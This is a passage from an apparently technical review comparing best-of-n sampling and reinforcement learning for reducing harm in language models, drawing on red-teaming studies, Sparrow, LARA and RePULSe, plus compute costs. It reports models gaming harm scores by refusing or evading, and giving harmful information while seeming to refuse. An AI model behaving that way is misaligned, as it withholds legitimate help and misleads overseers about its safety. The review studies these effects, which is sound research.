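The second view describes most of the results better, though often not for the reason its formulas give. Judged harm stayed low under RL partly because policies refused more or answered less helpfully, which the formulas for ideal RL leave out. The studies also tested only limited optimization. Welbl and colleagues drew at most four outputs, and the RL runs with Jev lasted 300 steps. Judged harm might have risen later, especially in runs whose rewards kept the policy from resorting to refusals.

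The refusal results matter most for the third view. A policy can be less than 2 nats of KL from a model that answers most questions and still refuse nearly all of them, so a modest KL doesn't show that the policy is still useful.

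## Which method removes more harm in published comparisons?

The experiments in the previous section each optimized a harm score with only one method, so they can't show which method removes more harm. Three studies published between 2022 and 2026 used both best-of-n sampling and RL to make a model less harmful. In one, people who tried to provoke harmful answers had the least success against best-of-n sampling. In the other two, a model trained with RL did better. None of the three compared the methods at equal KL, and only one used a score much like a harm classifier's.

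### Preference scores and harm scores

The other two studies used preference models, which are reward models trained on pairs of texts in which people have marked the less harmful one. Training adjusts the scores s so that this formula fits people's choices:

P(A is less harmful than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(B) − s(A)))

A preference model's predictions depend only on the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction, so no particular score separates harmful from harmless text. The model therefore has no miss rate or false alarm rate unless the developer adds a cutoff score. A harm classifier learns from labels on single texts and estimates the probability that each text is harmful.

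This difference affects RL much more than best-of-n, which uses only the ranking. Preference scores have no upper or lower limit, so training on them is more like training on log-odds than on a harm score between 0 and 1. The second view's arguments about bounded scores therefore don't apply to most of the evidence below.

### Attackers against both methods

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, had 324 crowdworkers try to make Anthropic's chat assistants behave badly, a practice called red teaming. The assistants had 2.7, 13 or 52 billion parameters. Each crowdworker talked to a randomly assigned assistant without knowing its type, then rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

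Best-of-n sampling and RL both started from a language model prompted with 14 example conversations, and both used the same preference model, which was the same size as the assistant. The researchers call the preference model's output a harmlessness score, but they also trained it to predict helpfulness, because an assistant can be harmless simply by refusing to help.

At every turn, the attacker saw two replies and continued with the more harmful one. For selection, the system drew 16 replies and showed the two with the best scores. If the attacker always chose the lower-scoring one, the conversation continued with the second-best of 16. With no ties, its KL is 1.29 nats, compared with 1.84 for the best of 16. KL adds up over turns, so a four-turn conversation comes to about 5 nats.

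Showing the attacker two replies per turn made this a harder test for best-of-16 than ordinary use would be. Suppose that 90% of the starting model's replies to a provocation are harmful and that the preference model ranks every harmless reply above every harmful one. If only the top reply is shown, it is harmful only when all 16 are, which happens 19% of the time. If the top two are shown, both are harmless only when at least two of the 16 are, so the attacker sees a harmful reply 51% of the time. The RL assistants also gave the attacker two chances per turn.

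The ranking of the methods depended on the judge and the model size:

- By the attackers' own ratings, selection was the hardest to break at every size.
- By the harmlessness score, RL improved steadily with size, and at 52 billion parameters it was level with selection.

The harmlessness score is weak evidence here because both methods had optimized it. Ganguli and colleagues point out that the RL models were explicitly trained to improve this score. Their main finding, that RL models become harder to attack as they grow, also depends on this score, since the attackers' ratings showed no clear trend with size. The attackers' ratings are more independent but noisy. When three reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations, they agreed little with one another or with the attackers (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

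The experiment also can't separate the effect of the assistant's size from that of the preference model's size, because the two grew together. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which describes how these models were trained, suggests that larger preference models learn helpfulness and harmlessness together more easily, whatever the mix of training data. RL may therefore improve with size partly because the preference model scores responses better.

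Selection seems to have reduced harm partly through evasive replies. Ganguli and colleagues had the impression that its replies were harmless but evasive, though they did not measure this. This may be because selection can only choose among replies that the starting model already writes. If those are all either harmful or evasive, using a score that also values helpfulness can't yield a better one. RL can make rare kinds of replies common, such as those that decline the request and explain why.

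Both methods still left a tail of very harmful conversations in the distribution of scores. In the published examples, the assistants first went along with a harmful request and objected only later.

### RL and reranking together

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) uses the score most like a harm classifier's. The researchers built Sparrow, a dialogue agent based on DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, and gave it 23 rules. Some rules concern harm, such as bans on threats and on claims to have feelings, and others concern correctness, such as bans on financial advice and on claims to have a body. Participants received one rule at a time, tried to make the agent break it, and then reported whether it had. The researchers used these reports to train a rule model that predicts whether a reply violates a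 given rule.

They combined the rule model's scores with those of preference models, which served as a proxy for helpfulness, and used the combined scores in two ways. They trained the agent on them with A2C, an RL algorithm. At answer time, the system could also generate several replies, half of them with evidence from a web search, and return the one with the best combined score. This reranking is best-of-n, except that the samples come from two distributions, one with search evidence and one without.

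Raters preferred Sparrow to agents that relied on prompting, reranking or supervised training alone. Participants who tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule succeeded in 8% of conversations, and Glaese and colleagues report that it resisted these attacks much better than the baselines. This comparison favours a system trained with RL over reranking alone, but it measures violations of all kinds of rules, not harm specifically.

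The researchers also retrained their reward models on conversations with improved versions of the agent, which is the first view's remedy. A developer who trained once against a fixed classifier might get a worse result.

The gain from combining the methods is easiest to calculate for verdicts. On the prompt from the section on ideal RL, where 90% of answers were flagged, best-of-4 alone left 66% flagged and ideal RL alone left 37%. Applying best-of-4 to that RL policy lowers the share to 0.37⁴, or 1.9%. Best-of-n without RL would need about 38 draws to reach the same share. Both approaches produce the same policy, with a KL of 2.17 nats, so the combination saves computing time but removes no additional harm. With the running example's error rates, judged harm on this prompt would still be near its floor of 49%.

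The methods Glaese and colleagues used to train Sparrow improved rule-following but could also make distributional harms worse. These harms appear only over many replies, for example if an agent serves some groups worse than others, so scores for single replies can't detect them. Welbl and colleagues found a similar pattern with toxicity filters, so neither selection nor training avoids the problem.

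### Selection with a price on harm

The most recent comparison is Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*. Their method, LARA, starts from the aim of *Safe RLHF* (2023), an RL method that maximizes helpfulness while keeping average harm within a budget. One preference model supplies a helpfulness reward r, and another supplies a cost c, which is higher for more harmful answers. LARA combines them into one score,

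r − λ · c

where λ is the price of harm. For the tilted policy on this combined score, average cost can only fall as λ rises. The researchers can therefore find the λ that just meets the budget by binary search, using answers already sampled from the reference policy. Best-of-n then picks the answer with the highest combined score.

The search finds the right price for the tilted policy. Best-of-n only resembles that policy, so the price needn't be exactly right for it. The researchers also chose λ cautiously, at the upper end of its estimated range. With best-of-20 on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the results were:

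| Budget for average cost | λ | Average cost reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | out of reach |

Every policy in the table is best-of-20, so if no scores tie they all have the same KL, 2.05 nats. But their average costs range from −3.50 to −4.52, depending on how strongly the selection favors helpfulness. This illustrates the third view's objection that equal KL doesn't mean equal harm. Selecting from 20 draws also limits how far the average cost can fall. In the last rows, raising λ tenfold, from 1.66 to 17.37, lowers it by only 0.14.

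For the main comparison, Chittepu and colleagues set the Llama model's budget at −4. They compared best-of-20 with two fine-tuned models, one trained with Safe RLHF and the other with SafeDPO, which learns from preference pairs without an RL loop. All three methods started from the same reference policy. Two separate Beaver models scored helpfulness and harm on 1,024 test prompts, and GPT-4o-mini rated both from 1 to 10.

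Safe RLHF, the RL baseline, had the best trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness according to both judges. On the Beaver scores, best-of-20 was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless. GPT-4o-mini rated the two about equal. The paper's summary that best-of-n approaches the fine-tuned direct alignment baselines applies to SafeDPO, not Safe RLHF.

The measured effect of the harm penalty, weighted by λ, depended on which model judged the answers. With λ = 0, best-of-20 selected only for helpfulness, and the Beaver cost model rated its answers as highly harmful. This resembles Wachi and colleagues' finding that ranking by a helpfulness reward can bring harmful answers back. But GPT-4o-mini's ratings were nearly the same at λ = 0, at the calibrated λ and at a larger λ.

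Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o-mini, whose ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver models. A judge that treats both as general quality would miss a gain in one that came at the expense of the other. That is plausible, but a less favourable explanation is that the Beaver cost model may share errors with the researchers' own, which they trained using data and methods from Safe RLHF, the project that produced the Beaver models. In that case, some of the improvement on the Beaver scores would not be a reduction in harm. Human ratings could decide between these explanations, but the study has none.

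The study doesn't report KL, so RL may have done better because it moved further from the reference policy. Best-of-20 has a KL of at most 2.05 nats. Safe RLHF wasn't held to that limit, and Gao and colleagues found that PPO can move much further.

A high score for Safe RLHF also doesn't rule out the kind of gaming seen in the WildGuard runs. *Safe RLHF* reports attacking its own model between training rounds and finding answers that gave harmful information while refusing, or gave it first and criticized it afterwards. The paper describes such answers as an intermediate stage that arises when training improves helpfulness and harmlessness together.

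Selection can reach a higher KL without more draws if it works on parts of an answer. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) trains a prefix scorer, a model that predicts the quality of a finished answer from its beginning. Its blockwise version draws K continuations of M tokens each, keeps the best, and repeats until the answer is complete. Each choice adds at most ln K − (K − 1)/K nats, so an answer of eight blocks with K = 4 can reach 5.1 nats, compared with 0.64 for ordinary best-of-4. Ordinary best-of-n would need about 440 draws to reach 5.1 nats, while the blockwise method generates no more text than best-of-4.

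*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* notes that blockwise selection, like best-of-n, isn't designed to be optimal for PPO's KL-penalized objective. A higher KL helps only if the prefix scorer is accurate. Chittepu and colleagues tested a version of controlled decoding that adjusts one token at a time. Among the token-level methods, it was the most harmless on the Beaver scores and the strongest overall, but its answers were less helpful than the reference policy's. Best-of-20 on whole answers had a better trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness.

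### Why standard RL stalls on rare harms

RL has a weakness that none of these comparisons tested. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO directly lower an output's probability only when the policy generates that output. As training makes harmful outputs rarer, these corrections also become rarer. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with an actual toxicity classifier but did not test best-of-n.

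In their small experiment, DistilGPT2 completed the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens. The reward was the classifier's logit for non-toxic text, which has no fixed range. The researchers counted an output as bad if it contained any token from a short list, mostly swear words. Because the outputs were so short, they could calculate the probability of bad outputs exactly, without estimating it from samples or using a second classifier.

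PPO and a simpler algorithm, RLOO, both lowered this probability quickly at first, then barely lowered it further. RePULSe, the paper's own method, kept lowering it and ended far below the other two. All three had almost the same average reward, so the difference could not be seen from the reward alone.

The batch size helps explain the stall. Each training step used 500 samples. When one output in 10,000 is bad, only about one batch in 20 contains a bad output. When one in a million is bad, only about one batch in 2,000 does. The other batches can make bad outputs less likely only indirectly, by making other outputs more likely or through generalization from similar text.

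Larger batches would not remove the problem, because the average update also shrinks as bad outputs become rarer. Suppose a bad output has reward −1 and a good one 0, and training adjusts only the log-odds of a bad output. If bad outputs have probability p, one unit of standard training lowers these log-odds by 2p(1 − p). Updates at p = 0.1% are about a tenth of their size at 1%, so each further tenfold reduction in p takes about ten times as long as the one before.

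RePULSe adds a second part to the training loss that lowers the probability of outputs drawn from a different distribution:

target(y) ∝ π(y) · exp(−c · reward(y))

This is a tilted policy in reverse, which starts from the current policy π and makes badly scored outputs more common. With c = 10, an output with reward −1 gains a factor of about 22,000 over one with reward 0. Bad outputs therefore dominate the target until they become rarer than about one in 22,000, and until then the additional correction hardly weakens. For the simplified model, with the additional loss weighted by 0.1 (a weight and a c within the ranges that worked best in the experiments), the training times are:

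| Fall in the share of bad outputs | Standard RL | With the additional loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 1% | 47 units | 9 units |
| 1% to 0.1% | 452 units | 11 units |
| 0.1% to 0.01% | 4,502 units | 14 units |

These figures assume plain gradient steps and perfect samples from the target. The experiments used the Adam optimizer, which rescales its steps, so the times there would differ.

Sampling from the target is the hard part, because the current policy rarely writes the outputs that hold most of the target's probability. Zhao and colleagues therefore train a second language model, the proposal, to write outputs that score badly. They weight each sample by its target probability divided by its probability under the proposal, so that the weighted samples approximate the target. The proposal keeps learning as the policy improves. A developer who used RePULSe at scale would have a model trained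 to be harmful, and the researchers warn that someone could steal or misuse it.

RePULSe was also tested on two chat models, SmolLM with 135 million parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion, using a mix of harmful and ordinary prompts. It again reduced bad outputs with a smaller loss of average reward, even with half as many policy updates. An automated attack that adds ten optimized tokens to a prompt also appeared to succeed less often against it. But these runs used general reward models, and an output counted as bad if the same reward model scored it below a cutoff. The runs therefore show that RePULSe improves the worst reward-model scores, but they did not measure judged harm.

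The advantage also depends on long training. With a weaker KL penalty, RL takes longer to converge, and standard methods with twice as many policy updates did much better than RePULSe.

Best-of-n doesn't have this weakness, because it checks each answer when the model writes it. If one output in 10,000 is harmful and the classifier catches 90% of such outputs, redrawing flagged answers lowers the harmful share about tenfold, to one in 100,000, and the reduction is just as large for rarer failures. Further draws don't help, because the classifier misses the harmful outputs that remain. Best-of-n may therefore work better than standard RL for rare harms that the classifier recognizes. On very provocative prompts, where most outputs are harmful, RL needs far fewer draws.

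### The studies side by side

| Study | Score optimized | Selection | Training | Judge of harm | Result | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | Preference model for harmlessness and helpfulness | Best two of 16 | RL from human feedback | Attackers' ratings; the preference model | Selection hardest to attack; level with RL at the largest size on the preference score | Not part of the comparison |
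| Glaese and colleagues | Rule-violation model plus preference models | Reranking of several replies | A2C | People trying to break a rule | Sparrow broke the rule in 8% of attacks, a much lower share than the baselines | Not part of the comparison |
| Chittepu and colleagues | Helpfulness reward minus λ times cost | Best-of-20 | Safe RLHF; SafeDPO | Beaver models; GPT-4o-mini | Safe RLHF had the best trade-off; best-of-20 was close to SafeDPO | Not reported; at most 2.05 nats for selection |
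| Zhao and colleagues, small experiment | Toxicity classifier's logit | None | RLOO, PPO, RePULSe | Exact probability of listed words | Standard RL stalled; RePULSe went much lower | Only as a penalty, in one variant |
| Zhao and colleagues, chat models | General reward models | None | RLOO, PPO, RePULSe | The same reward models | RePULSe had fewer very low scores at a similar average | Only as a penalty |

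None of these studies tests both best-of-n and RL against the same harm classifier over a range of KL values, with an independent judge measuring the harm. Ganguli and colleagues came closest by using the same starting model and score for both methods, but they tested only n = 16, and the score came from a preference model rather than a harm classifier. The results therefore rank particular systems, each with its own amount of optimization, and don't show which method would remove more harm at the same KL, say 1 nat.

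### What each method costs to run

Ganguli and colleagues say that RL takes more computation than best-of-n sampling to train but less to use. If the scoring model is as large as the policy, generating an answer and scoring it take roughly the same amount of computation. Best-of-n therefore uses about 2n times as much computation per answer as a trained model, which generates one answer and doesn't score it.

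During RL, each sample costs about six units: one to generate it, one to score it, one to calculate its probability under the reference policy, and three to update the weights. With S training samples, RL becomes cheaper overall after

6S / (2n − 1)

answers. Zhao and colleagues' standard RL runs on the 1-billion-parameter Llama model provide a realistic S. They used 20,000 prompts, four samples per prompt and four passes through the data, or 320,000 samples in all. The scoring model was the same size as the policy. The break-even points are then:

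| Method at answer time | Cost per answer | RL becomes cheaper after |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold rejection, 1.16 draws on average | 2.3 units | 1.5 million answers |
| Best-of-4 | 8 units | 274,000 answers |
| Best-of-16 | 32 units | 62,000 answers |
| Best-of-20 | 40 units | 49,000 answers |

A popular service would quickly pass all of these break-even points. But the count understates what RL requires, because it covers only one training run. Zhao and colleagues needed many more runs to find good settings, and ten runs of the same size would multiply the break-even points by ten. Neither column includes building the scoring model, which both methods need. A developer who keeps the classifier running as a filter after RL also uses at least one more unit per answer.

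Selection methods are easier to update than RL. When a developer changes the classifier or the safety rules, best-of-n can use the new scores immediately, while RL needs another training run. LARA's calibration also takes little compute compared with RL training. It used 20 answers to each of 2,000 prompts, as many as best-of-20 generates to answer 2,000 users, and the 10,000 repeated estimates of λ took about two minutes.

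Selection also affects how long users wait. A system can generate its n draws in parallel, but ordinary best-of-n can't show the first word until every draw is complete and scored. Blockwise selection can show text after the first M tokens, and a trained model can show each token as it generates it.
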